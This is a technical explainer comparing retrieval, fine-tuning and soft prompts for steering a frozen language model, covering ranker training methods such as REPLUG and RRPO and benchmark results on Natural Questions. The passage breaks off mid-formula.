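# Steering a Frozen Language Model Through Its Prompt: Retrieved Context, Fine-Tuning and Learned Vectors Compared

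## Weights, prompts and what it means to keep a model frozen

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Those probabilities depend on the numbers inside the model, which training fixed, and on the text it receives. Someone who wants a different answer can change the numbers through more training, or change the text by writing or finding something better to give the model. A hybrid method leaves the model's numbers unchanged and uses training to produce a small set of extra inputs that no text could express.

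A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or sometimes single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, so a page of 3,000 characters comes to roughly 850 tokens. The model's weights are its internal numbers. Pretraining, the first round of training, sets them by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, and any fact the model can produce unaided comes from them. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions. After that, nothing in an ordinary conversation changes the weights.

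Context is all the text a model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, documents, examples, earlier turns of the conversation and the question itself. The context window is the limit on its length, and newly generated text also counts toward that limit, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for current flagship Claude models, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A chat application sends the whole conversation again at every turn because the model keeps nothing between turns. An assistant that seems to remember a preference from last week saved a note at the time, and the software now inserts that note before the user's first message, without changing the weights.

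All of this fits in one expression:

p(y | c, x; θ)

A model with weights θ gives output y the probability p(y | c, x; θ), where x is the question and c is the added context. Because the model produces one token at a time, this probability is a product with one factor per token, p(y₁ | c, x; θ) · p(y₂ | c, x, y₁; θ) · …, and a single sentence in c can shift every factor.

A frozen model is one whose weights, θ, stay unchanged while someone applies it to a new use. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early question-answering system built around such a model, defines the word this way. The term is relative, because the model has already been through a great deal of training before its user gets it. For a business that rents a model over the internet, θ is frozen only in the sense that the business cannot change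 it, and the supplier decides when to swap in a new version. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) cites a measurement in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got 84% of answers right on a fixed task in March 2023, while the version released that June got 51%.

### Why the same weights give different answers

A frozen model can respond differently to different prompts because a function gives different outputs for different inputs. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes the mixture. The feed-forward network therefore receives input that depends on all the earlier tokens, even though its weights never change.

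Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, turned this into an exact statement. Let a be the vector that attention passes on for some token when the context is absent, a′ the vector when the context is present, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Now define

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. Running the block with the context therefore produces the same result as running it without the context on slightly different weights. The difference in weights is a single column of numbers times a single row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. It varies from token to token and disappears when the context is removed, and the computer never calculates or stores it.

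As Dherin and colleagues point out, the identity holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, and nobody would expect an untrained network to learn from a prompt. So the result shows that text can have the same effect as a small, temporary weight change, but it doesn't show whether that change helps. In trained models it often does. Given three customer messages marked "urgent" or "not urgent", a capable model will label a fourth by the same scheme, even if the scheme never appeared in its training data. Adapting to a task from instructions or examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

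Fine-tuning achieves the same result more slowly. A developer collects many labeled messages, measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights θ in small steps to reduce the difference. Afterwards the prompt no longer needs the examples, but the change also affects every later question, including those it was never meant for.

### A refund policy that changed yesterday

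Suppose an online shop cut its return period from 90 days to 30 yesterday. This morning, a customer asks the shop's support assistant whether they can return a kettle bought 45 days ago. The right answer is now no, but the assistant's model finished training months ago, so its weights hold the old rule at best.

Mistakes of this kind can cost money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's website chatbot had told a bereaved passenger to apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada did not say what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is evidence about liability for wrong answers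 but not about how language models fail.

The shop can apply its new rule by changing c. Someone replaces the policy page in the document store, and the software then places the new page in front of the customer's question. The change takes effect as soon as the page is saved, provided that the right page reaches the prompt. If the old page is still in the store, both may end up in the prompt. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around writing the operating policy for a retail support agent, deliberately includes this problem. The company's records disagree on several points, including where refunds go, and only one version is current.

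The shop can instead change θ. It writes several hundred sample conversations that apply the 30-day rule and trains the model on them, perhaps with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weight matrices. It then runs p(y | x; θ′), with no policy page in the prompt. If the policy changes, the shop has to train again. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the cost of a run grows with the data and that training degrades what the model could already do. Fine-tuning seems poorly suited to recent news. It seems better suited to things that change slowly, such as a patient tone or a sense of when to hand the customer to a person.

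The hybrid leaves θ unchanged and supplies vectors. The model turns every token into a vector before doing anything else, so those vectors don't have to come from words. The shop can place, say, a hundred extra vectors v, called a soft prompt, at the front of the input and adjust them by the same kind of training, which gives p(y | v, c, x; θ). A related method, activation steering, adds a vector to the model's internal activations instead. Levine and colleagues put the trained share at about 0.001% of the model's size, so there is little to train. But nobody can read v to check whether it contains 30 days or 90, and the shop has to train it again for each new rule.

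Dingler borrows a distinction between prompting, which searches for behaviour within the set a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning, which changes that set. The distinction seems right, but it does not settle how large the reachable set is, and a good part of the disagreement between the camps is about its size.

### Retrieval in one pass

A shop with a single policy page could paste it into every prompt, but one with fifty thousand pages of policies, product notes and old announcements needs a way to choose which pages to include. This is usually done with retrieval-augmented generation, which Tang and colleagues call the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its weights.

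Before any customer writes in, software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a retriever fetches perhaps 100 candidate passages, and a ranker, a small trained model, scores each one against the question. The program puts the best, perhaps ten, into the prompt with the question, and the reader, here the frozen model, answers from that prompt. The retriever is meant to find everything useful (recall), and the ranker is meant to filter out the rest (precision). The ranker can only choose among the passages the retriever found, so if the retriever misses the new refund page, that page won't reach the prompt.

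Two components choose the passages because they compare a question with a passage in different ways. The common kind of retriever encodes the two separately. It turns every passage into a vector in advance and stores it, so at question time it encodes only the question, then scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors. A ranker processes the question and passage together as one text, so it can relate every word of one to every word of the other. In the shop's case, the old and new refund pages differ in little more than a number and a date, so their stored vectors will probably be close together. The ranker processes the question, the number and the date together, but it will prefer the current page only if it learned to in training.

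Reading a question and a passage together is slow because none of the work can happen in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this joint method requires a full pass through the network for every pair. *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026), a study of question answering over policy documents, reports that a retriever takes about 15 milliseconds to search a million documents, while a ranker takes 50 to 150 milliseconds to score 20. At that rate, scoring all million documents would take between 40 minutes and two hours per question.

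Separate encoding also has a mathematical limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) studied how many dimensions m the vectors need if every possible set of k documents, out of n, must outscore the rest by at least 2γ for some question. They showed that the number of such sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)ᵐ. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296, while most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000. Real retrievers do worse than these lower bounds, and strong ones failed on a test made of simple sentences about things like who likes apples. Weller and colleagues recommend models that read the question and passage together as one way to avoid the limit.

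Adding a ranker usually makes search more accurate. *In Defense of Cross-Encoders for Zero-Shot Retrieval* (2022) used a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. Adding a ranker to plain keyword search raised the average over eight datasets from 0.441 to 0.496, although on one of them the score dropped from 0.442 to 0.277. Retrievers have improved since. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) found that when judging relevance takes some reasoning, using a language model as the ranker lifted a strong retriever from 22.3 to 35.1 on the same measure, scaled to 100. On ordinary searches by meaning, the strong retriever alone scored 63.1, while the best combination with a ranker scored 60.3. The delay a ranker adds now seems worthwhile mainly on harder questions. These scores also measure only whether relevant documents rise to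 the top, not whether the reader's answer improves.

Having the right documents in the prompt helps a great deal, but a model can still misapply them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose support agents must find and follow rules spread over 698 documents. Without the documents, models completed about 2% of tasks. With search, the best model completed 25.5%. Given exactly the documents each task required, the best completed only 39.7%. Some agents took a customer's word that a dispute had been approved. Others carried out requests in an order that the bank's rules made impossible. Newer models do better, and the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, drawn from the same framework, is 51.3%.

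### Three positions and four questions

Some researchers prefer to keep the model frozen and choose its text carefully, because text is quick to change, easy to inspect and harmless to the model's other abilities. Others prefer to train the weights, arguing that lasting skills and habits come from training and should not depend on a reminder in every prompt. A third group prefers to learn vectors, hoping to steer a frozen model further than any wording could while using a small fraction of the resources fine-tuning needs.

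These methods differ on four points. The first is how well they convey facts and skills. A model can probably pick up a 30-day rule from a page, but it is less clear that it can learn to handle an angry customer that way. The second is context length. The simulated bank's whole library, about 195,000 tokens, fits in a modern context window, but when Shi and colleagues pasted all of it into the prompt, success peaked at around 12%, well below what search achieved. The third is conduct, since an assistant told to refuse late refunds must keep refusing when the customer pleads, argues or lies. The fourth is access. A shop that rents its model can nearly always write the prompt, but it may be unable to train the weights (Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through the Claude API), and soft prompts require access to the model's internals that rental customers typically lack.

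## The case for leaving the model frozen and choosing its text

In 2022, the usual way to get the best result on a language task was to fine-tune a model for it, so a company with five tasks might train and run five models. That April, Levine and colleagues at AI21 Labs argued that most of this was unnecessary. Some developers had already fine-tuned one large model on dozens of tasks at once, but the team saw two problems with this. Training on the chosen tasks can damage unrelated abilities, and adding a task later may make the model worse at the earlier ones. The safe option is to retrain on all the tasks together, which costs millions of dollars for some models.

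A frozen model avoids both problems because its weights don't change. Developers add new abilities through small components outside the model, such as a ranker for questions about company documents. They can add, replace or remove one component without affecting the others, and all of them use the same large model. The team expected fine-tuning to become "typically an unnecessary extravagance".

The guarantee covers only the weights, but a model's answers also depend on its prompt. Two contradictory policy pages can interfere with each other when they share a prompt, unlike components that never run together. A frozen model also keeps its errors, such as the shop assistant's old 90-day rule, and only the prompt can override them. The team also counted LoRA among the frozen-model methods because it leaves the original weights intact, so their argument is mainly against full fine-tuning. It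 seems weaker against a LoRA addition that a developer switches on for one task and off afterwards.

None of this would matter much if frozen models gave worse answers, and in 2022 they often did. The team tried to show that better components around the model could close the gap. They built a network that computed a new soft prompt for each input, a scheme that ran the model twice, and a question-answering system centered on a ranker. The question-answering system comes closest to steering a model by choosing its text.

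### Seventeen passages out of 21 million

The system had to answer questions from Natural Questions, a collection of short-answer queries that people typed into Google, such as what Beijing used to be called. It drew its facts from English Wikipedia, split into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

The main retriever was DPR, from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). DPR is trained to give a question and its relevant passage similar vectors. It can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage about the villain Sauron, which a keyword search would probably miss. At least one of DPR's top 100 passages contained the answer for 85.4% of the test questions, compared with 73.7% for keyword search.

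A hundred passages were too many to fit in the reader model's context window. The team's smaller model had a window of 2,048 tokens, which held 17 passages on average, according to a shorter account of the same experiment, *Huge Frozen Language Models as Readers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Levine, Ram and colleagues, 2022).

The leading systems of the time dealt with this by fine-tuning a small reader built for long inputs. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced the best-known one, Fusion-in-Decoder. It processes each of the 100 passages separately, alongside the question, then generates an answer from the combined results. Handling the passages separately keeps the computation proportional to their number, whereas processing them as one long text would make it grow with the square. Izacard and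 Grave trained all 770 million parameters (individual weights) of the larger version for the task.

Levine and colleagues wanted to use reader models with 7 and 17 billion parameters because they expected them to have more background knowledge and reason better. They thought fine-tuning models that large on such long inputs would be prohibitively expensive, so they used a ranker to pick the passages for the context window.

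They built the ranker on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which takes very little compute to run compared with the reader. For each training question, they took one passage containing the answer and 23 unhelpful ones from the retriever's top 100. They trained the ranker to pick the right passage out of the 24 and to mark where the answer began and ended. Afterwards they used only its score for the whole passage. For each new question, the ranker scored all 100 passages, and the program added them to the prompt from the highest score down until the window was full.

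The reader answered from that prompt with its weights frozen, but the team had also trained a soft prompt to steer it, using about 80,000 questions. Every frozen reader in their comparison had a soft prompt, so we can't tell from the results how well this one would have done with chosen text alone.

The ranker did much better on questions it had trained on than on new ones. A soft prompt trained on its output for those familiar questions would have learned from better passages than it would receive in use. To avoid this, the team split the training questions at random into two halves and trained a separate ranker on each. Each ranker then chose passages for the half it had not trained on, and the team used those passages to train the soft prompt. A third ranker, trained on all the training questions, prepared the prompts for the development set, which researchers use to compare designs, and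 for the final test set.

### A tie with a much smaller model

The standard score on this benchmark is exact match, which counts an answer as right if it is identical to one on a list of acceptable answers, ignoring capitals, articles, punctuation and extra spaces.

Recall at the reader's input is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears in the text the reader receives. On the development set, with DPR and the 7-billion-parameter reader, the ranker raised recall from 77.2% to 80.4% and exact match from 46.6% to 48.7%. With a stronger retriever that combined keyword search and learned vectors, the ranker raised recall from 81.4% to 83.2% and exact match from 49.5% to 50.8%.

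The test set allows a comparison with fine-tuned readers. Retro, in the first row, has retrieval built into its architecture and pretraining. FiD-Distill is Fusion-in-Decoder with a better retriever.

| Reader | Weights | Retriever | Passages read | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retro, 7.5 billion | fine-tuned | DPR | 20 | 45.5 |
| AI21, 7 billion, no ranker | frozen | DPR | about 17 | 48.8 |
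| AI21, 7 billion, with ranker | frozen | DPR | about 17 | 49.9 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 770 million | fine-tuned | DPR | 100 | 51.4 |
| AI21, 17 billion, with ranker | frozen | DPR | about 17 | 51.6 |
| AI21, 7 billion, with ranker | frozen | combined | about 17 | 51.9 |
| AI21, 17 billion, with ranker | frozen | combined | about 17 | 53.7 |
| FiD-Distill, 770 million | fine-tuned | improved DPR | 100 | 53.7 |

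The frozen reader's 0.2-point lead over Fusion-in-Decoder is a tie, since it amounts to about seven of the test set's 3,610 questions. Saying that the frozen reader matches FiD-Distill also slightly overstates its result, because *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) reports 54.4 for FiD-Distill.

The more serious objection is that the frozen readers were larger. The one that matched Fusion-in-Decoder was 22 times as large. The 7-billion-parameter frozen reader was nine times as large as Fusion-in-Decoder and still scored 1.5 points lower when both used DPR. The most even comparison is with Retro, which the frozen 7-billion-parameter model beat by 3.3 points without any ranker, while reading a subset of the same passages. But the two models had different pretraining, so frozen weights may not be the reason.

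Fine-tuning a small reader did not take much compute either. Izacard and Grave report using 425 GPU hours to train on 100 passages per question. Training mostly on fewer passages cut this to 147 hours and lowered the score by half a point. For someone who only wants to answer trivia questions from Wikipedia, the small fine-tuned model looks like the better choice, since it takes far less compute to run. The frozen reader makes more sense for a company that already runs a large model for other work and can add question answering with just a ranker and a soft prompt.

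Both camps agreed that the facts should come from text. An 11-billion-parameter model that Google had fine-tuned to answer from memory scored 36.6 on the benchmark, while Fusion-in-Decoder, with a fourteenth of the parameters and a plain keyword search of Wikipedia, scored 44.1. The camps disagreed over whether to train the model that reads the text.

### Where the wrong answers came from

The development scores give a rough idea of which component was causing the wrong answers. Dividing exact match by recall gives 46.6/77.2 = 0.604 without the ranker and 48.7/80.4 = 0.606 with it. With the stronger retriever, the ratios are 0.608 and 0.611. When the answer was in the prompt, the reader produced it about six times in ten, and better selection hardly changed that rate. If that rate held for every question, perfect recall would give an exact match of about 61%.

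No ranker could have achieved perfect recall, because DPR's top 100 contained the answer for only 84.3% of development questions, as Izacard and Grave found. Combining that figure with the AI21 results, and assuming for now that the reader was never right without the answer in its prompt, each 100 questions divide roughly like this:

- The retriever missed the answer in 15.7.
- The ranker left it out of the prompt in 3.9.
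- The reader had the answer in front of it and still got 31.7 wrong.
- The reader got 48.7 right.

A flawless ranker would have raised exact match only to about 51%. Most of the remaining loss lay in the reader.

Rankers can still be useful. The ranker here had 17 places to fill, and with that many, even a mediocre ordering will usually include the right passage. In a separate test, Izacard and Grave reduced the number of passages given to their own reader from 100 to 10. Exact match fell from 48.2 to 42.9 when they kept DPR's first ten, but only to 46.8 when they kept the ten that the reader had drawn on most.

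The breakdown needs several corrections, and they pull in different directions. A reader can answer some questions unaided. The same 7-billion-parameter model, with a soft prompt but no documents, got 19.8% of the development questions right. To allow for this, let r be recall, a the reader's accuracy when the answer is in the prompt, and b its accuracy when it is not. Then

exact match = r·a + (1 − r)·b

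With recall r = 0.804 and exact match at 48.7%, setting b, the accuracy when retrieval fails, to zero gives a = 60.6%, as before. Setting b to 19.8% lowers the estimate of the reader's accuracy slightly, to a = 55.7%. Perfect recall would therefore give an exact match between 56% and 61%, probably nearer the top, since the questions the retriever misses are likely to be obscure ones that the model can't answer from memory either.

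Recall also counts passages that contain the right words by accident. Izacard and Grave give the example of the question "where was Ada Lovelace born?" and a sentence stating that she died in London, which contains the correct answer but doesn't support it. A reader that fails on such a passage lacked the evidence it needed, so the ratio understates the reader's performance. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a rough measure of the problem in *Sufficient Context*. They labeled 115 deliberately difficult cases by whether the text held enough information to answer the question. Checking for the answer string matched these labels 81% of the time, with errors in both directions.

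The scoring matters most. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) re-marked several systems' answers to 301 of these questions by hand. The official list gives "Peking" as Beijing's former name, so exact match marks "Jicheng" wrong, although it is an older name and also correct. Hand-marking raised Fusion-in-Decoder's score from 47.8% to 64.8%, and that of a smaller version of FiD-Distill from 50.8% to 73.1%. Nobody re-marked the frozen reader, but if it gained as much, and mostly on questions where the answer was in its prompt, its failures would fall from 31.7 in every 100 questions to between 9 and 15. The retriever might then account for the largest loss, and the ranker would still account for the smallest.

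### Adding text and training nothing in the reader

The soft prompt leaves open how much text can do by itself. Several members of the AI21 team took up this question the next year in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023). They put a retrieved document in front of the text that an unmodified model was continuing, and called the method In-Context RALM.

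Most of the tests measured plain text prediction. The program uses the last 32 tokens as a keyword query and places the best-matching passage at the front of the prompt. The model then predicts four tokens before the program searches again. Searching more often improved predictions, but the model has to reprocess the text that follows each new passage.

They measured the results in perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On a set of Wikipedia articles that they had removed from the search collection, the 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 improved from 26.3 to 21.5 with retrieved documents. That beat the 762-million-parameter version without documents, at 22.0. Adding a trained ranker brought the smaller model to 19.7, slightly better than the 1.5-billion-parameter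 version at 20.0. The ranker was trained on the predictions of the smallest GPT-2, but it also helped the largest one, which improved from 16.6 to 15.4 when the ranker was added to keyword search. A developer can therefore train a ranker with a small model and use it with a larger one. With keyword search alone, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model matched the 66-billion-parameter version.

The benefit may shrink as models improve. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA went from 9.9 to 8.8, but the 33-billion-parameter version went only from 6.3 to 6.1. Both models had Wikipedia in their training data, so the larger one may have remembered more of it.

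On Natural Questions, adding two passages retrieved by DPR to the prompt raised the exact-match score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 12.0 to 31.0. On a set of quiz questions, where the model already did much better without retrieval, the score rose from 54.8 to 60.1. These are large gains for a method that takes a few lines of code. Ram and colleagues stressed that the method suits models available only over the internet, since it requires no access beyond sending text.

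Yet 31.0 is far below the soft-prompted readers' scores. At 7 billion parameters, LLaMA with two passages scored 28.0, while the AI21 model with about 17 passages and a soft prompt, but no ranker, scored 48.8. The extra passages probably explain only a little of this gap, because Ram and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the first two. The comparison is loose because the models also differ, but the soft prompt seems to explain much of the gap.

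The soft prompt may have helped partly by teaching the reader to answer in the expected form. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, without any documents. Human markers accepted 71.4% of its answers, but its exact match was only 12.6% because it tended to reply in full sentences, which didn't match the listed answers. Putting 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt raised exact match to 33.9% but the human score only to 75.8%, so ordinary text had taught the model much of the format. If the soft prompt mainly did the same, frozen models steered by text were closer to the fine-tuned readers than their exact-match scores suggested.

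### How the argument has changed since 2022

A hundred passages of 100 words come to less than 15,000 tokens, which fit easily in a current context window, so developers no longer need a ranker just to make the passages fit. Most models are now also trained to follow instructions, and developers usually steer them with written instructions instead of training a soft prompt, as the AI21 team did.

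Problems with readers lasted longer. Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much stronger than the 2022 readers, and sorted the questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them. Even when it was, the models got a fair number wrong, usually by giving a false answer rather than declining. The researchers concluded that better retrieval alone can't solve this kind of task. Adding documents also made the models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Those models are now well out of date, but in the simulated bank described earlier, agents with exactly the right documents still failed most tasks.

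This weakens the case for frozen models, since choosing better text can't fix a model that misuses good text. But fine-tuning didn't easily fix the problem either. When Joren and colleagues trained open models to reply "I don't know" more often, the models still gave false answers more often than they declined. A small separate model that decided when the main model should answer worked better, raising the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%. It also works with models whose weights only the supplier can access. This fits the 2022 advice to put new abilities in components outside the model.

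Researchers have since extended the argument from question answering to agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks over many steps. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent builds up a library of written skills. The paper starts from the premise that retraining costs too much for most deployed agents, so "all adaptation must come from the input". In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) add a point that the AI21 team did not mention, which is that every change to the weights requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing.

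They also tested the alternative on the same simulated bank, using a memory system that their company sells. An agent with keyword search over the bank's documents attempted 97 tasks four times each. After each attempt, the model received feedback and wrote a short rule that it could look up later. When the feedback was only "right" or "wrong", the success rate of Mistral Large, an open-weights model, was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When the feedback on a failed attempt also included the correct sequence of actions, the rate was 2.6 times as high as without the memory. With this fuller feedback, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

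Much of the improvement in those gains came from the agent looking up cases that someone had already solved for it, because it met the same 97 tasks repeatedly and the correction contained the solution. This would help support desks, which do see the same problems repeatedly, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would do better on problems it has never met.

A more distinctive result is that the rules also helped a model that hadn't written them. When Tablan and colleagues swapped the stores written by Mistral Large and Sonnet, Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points and Sonnet gained 6.6. A LoRA addition can't move between unrelated models like this because it consists of changes to one model's weights. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) makes the same point in favour of written memory, and adds that people can inspect and edit it. But many existing systems keep written memory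 as a flat collection or a single file, so the model has to read more for every question as the memory grows. The paper proposes retrieving only the entries relevant to the question, which again requires a component that can tell useful text from the rest.

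## How a small ranker learns which text helps a frozen model

Training a ranker means adjusting its weights so that better passages score higher, so someone first has to decide what "better" means. In search it has usually meant relevance, which is whether a passage is about the thing the question asks. A developer steering a frozen model cares more about usefulness, which is whether the model answers better with the passage than without it. If y is the right answer to question x, the usefulness of passage d is

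u(d) = p(y | d, x; θ) − p(y | x; θ)

A passage's relevance depends only on the passage and the question, but its usefulness also depends on the frozen model's weights, θ, and on the rest of the prompt. A relevant passage adds little if the model can already produce the same information without it. A second copy of the shop's refund page is as relevant as the first but adds nothing. The old refund page is also on topic, but it makes a right answer less likely.

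*Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example. For the question "Who discovered penicillin?", a standard ranker might prefer a long historical article when a short timeline entry would help the reader more. The paper also reports a more serious case, on questions that need facts from several articles. The reader got 24.2% of these exactly right using the top results of a keyword search, but 17.0% after an off-the-shelf ranker reordered the results, slightly less than the 17.8% it got with no passages. On simpler questions, the same ranker raised the score from 20.3% to 31.2%. Some of the drop on the multi-article questions may be ordinary misranking, because a passage holding half of an answer often doesn't look like an answer.

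The kettle question from earlier allows a comparison of the different ways to train a ranker. Suppose the retriever returns three passages:

1. the old refund page, with the 90-day rule
2. the new refund page, with the 30-day rule
3. a notice that the refund rules have changed, without the new figure

Before training, the ranker scores them 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Here the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the ranker puts the outdated page first.

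### Relevance labels from people

In the oldest method, people mark which passages are relevant to each question, and the ranker is trained to give those passages a larger share. If an annotator marks only the new refund page, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −ln 0.24 = 1.41. It approaches zero as that page's share approaches one. Each training step changes a passage's score in proportion to its target share minus its current share. The old page's score falls (−0.67), the new page's rises (+0.76), and the notice's falls a little (−0.09).

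Training this way takes little compute because it never calls the reader. The labels also work for any reader, and developers can start from public collections such as MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with marked passages. But an annotator who judges by topic may well mark both refund pages as relevant, so the ranker wouldn't learn to prefer the current one. Annotators can also check only a few passages per question, so training usually treats good passages that nobody checked as bad ones. The AI21 team's 2022 ranker was trained without annotators by counting a passage as relevant if it contained the answer, but those labels don't take the reader into account either.

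### The reader's probability of the right answer

A frozen model can supply the labels instead. For each passage, a program puts the passage in front of the question, runs the model, and records the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

*Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2022) trains a retriever to choose worked examples for the prompt rather than documents. Its method, EPR, collects candidate examples for each training question and measures how probable each one makes the correct output. It labels the best candidates positive and the worst negative, then trains the retriever to separate the two groups. This loses some information, because a candidate that barely helps can get the same label as one that helps a lot.

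Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, kept the probabilities themselves. They trained a retriever, but the same loss works for a ranker. For a text x with a known continuation y, the retriever fetches 20 documents, and the program computes two distributions over them:

P(d | x) = exp(s(d, x)/γ) / Σ exp(s(d′, x)/γ)

Q(d | x, y) = exp(p(y | d, x)/β) / Σ exp(p(y | d′, x)/β)

Both sums run over the 20 documents. P comes from the retriever's scores s, and Q comes from the language model's probability for the true continuation. The constants γ and β are temperatures, and a lower temperature exaggerates the differences between documents. Shi and colleagues used 0.1. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match:

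KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(d | x) · ln[P(d | x) / Q(d | x, y)]

Only the retriever's weights change.

Suppose the reader gives the right answer to the kettle question a probability of 0.1 after the old page, 0.6 after the new page and 0.2 after the notice. At a temperature of 0.1, Q is (0.01, 0.98, 0.02). With the ranker's temperature at 1, P is still (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and the KL divergence between them is 2.88. A gradient step changes each score by a small step size times −P·(ln(P/Q) − KL), which is −1.16 for the old page, +1.04 for the new page and +0.11 for the notice.

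The old page's score falls and the new page's rises. The notice's score also rises slightly, even though its target share of 0.02 is below its current 0.09. The old page's share is about a hundred times too large and the notice's only five times, so at first almost any shift away from the old page reduces the loss. If the three scores could move freely until P equalled Q, they would end at −1 for the old page, 4 for the new page and 0 for the notice. The notice would return to its starting score, but its share would be smaller because the new page's score had risen. It would also rank above the old page. The single human label could never have produced that order, because it lowers the scores of both the old page and the notice without letting the notice overtake. In a real ranker, all the scores depend on the same weights, so they can't move this independently.

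Shi and colleagues trained on 800,000 stretches of general text, 256 tokens each, using the first half as the query and the second half as the text to predict. The probabilities came from Curie, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Every 3,000 steps they had to re-encode all 36 million documents because the stored vectors no longer matched the retriever. A ranker doesn't need this step because it stores no vectors. The probability of 128 tokens in a row is practically zero whatever the document, so reusing the formula for Q unchanged would make Q almost uniform. Using an average per token would avoid this.

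Once trained, the system puts each of the top ten documents into a separate copy of the prompt and averages the model's predictions, giving more weight to documents with higher scores. The model can therefore use all ten documents even if they don't fit in its context window together, but it has to run ten times.

The team measured text prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, documents from the untrained retriever improved the score by an average of 4.7%, and documents from the trained one improved it by 7.7%. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.77 with the untrained retriever and to 0.75 with the trained one. Training the retriever helped all eight models, though the probabilities used to train it came only from Curie.

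The benefit was much smaller on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Adding documents from the untrained retriever raised the score of OpenAI's Codex model from 68.3 to 71.4, and training the retriever raised it only to 71.8. This may be because the retriever was trained to pick documents that help a model continue ordinary text, and those won't necessarily help it answer exam questions.

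A related method needs neither training nor a known answer. In *LLM-Confidence Reranker*, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) have the model answer several times with a passage in the prompt, group the answers by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The method then ranks passages higher if they produce more confidence. This raised a standard ranking score by up to 20.6%, but that score measured the relevance of the passages, not the quality of the answers. The old refund page would probably lead the model to tell the customer "yes" every time, which the method would count as high confidence.

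### The quality of the finished answer

REPLUG tests one passage at a time, while most reader models receive several together. Two passages can be sufficient only when combined, and two good ones can duplicate each other. Scoring passages by the probability of one exact answer also misses correct answers that are worded differently. Wu and colleagues therefore trained rankers on the reader model's final answer. Their method, RRPO, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and becomes more likely to repeat those that turn out well.

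Keyword search first fetches 100 passages, and the ranker's scores become shares as before. In training, the program doesn't simply take the top few. It draws passages at random according to their shares, without putting any back, so it sometimes tries passages that the current ranking would leave out. In the kettle example it draws the old page first with probability 0.67. The remaining shares then add up to only 0.33, so the new page comes next with probability 0.24/0.33, or about 0.73. In general, the chance of drawing passage i is

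π(i) = pᵢ / (1 − sum of the shares already drawn)

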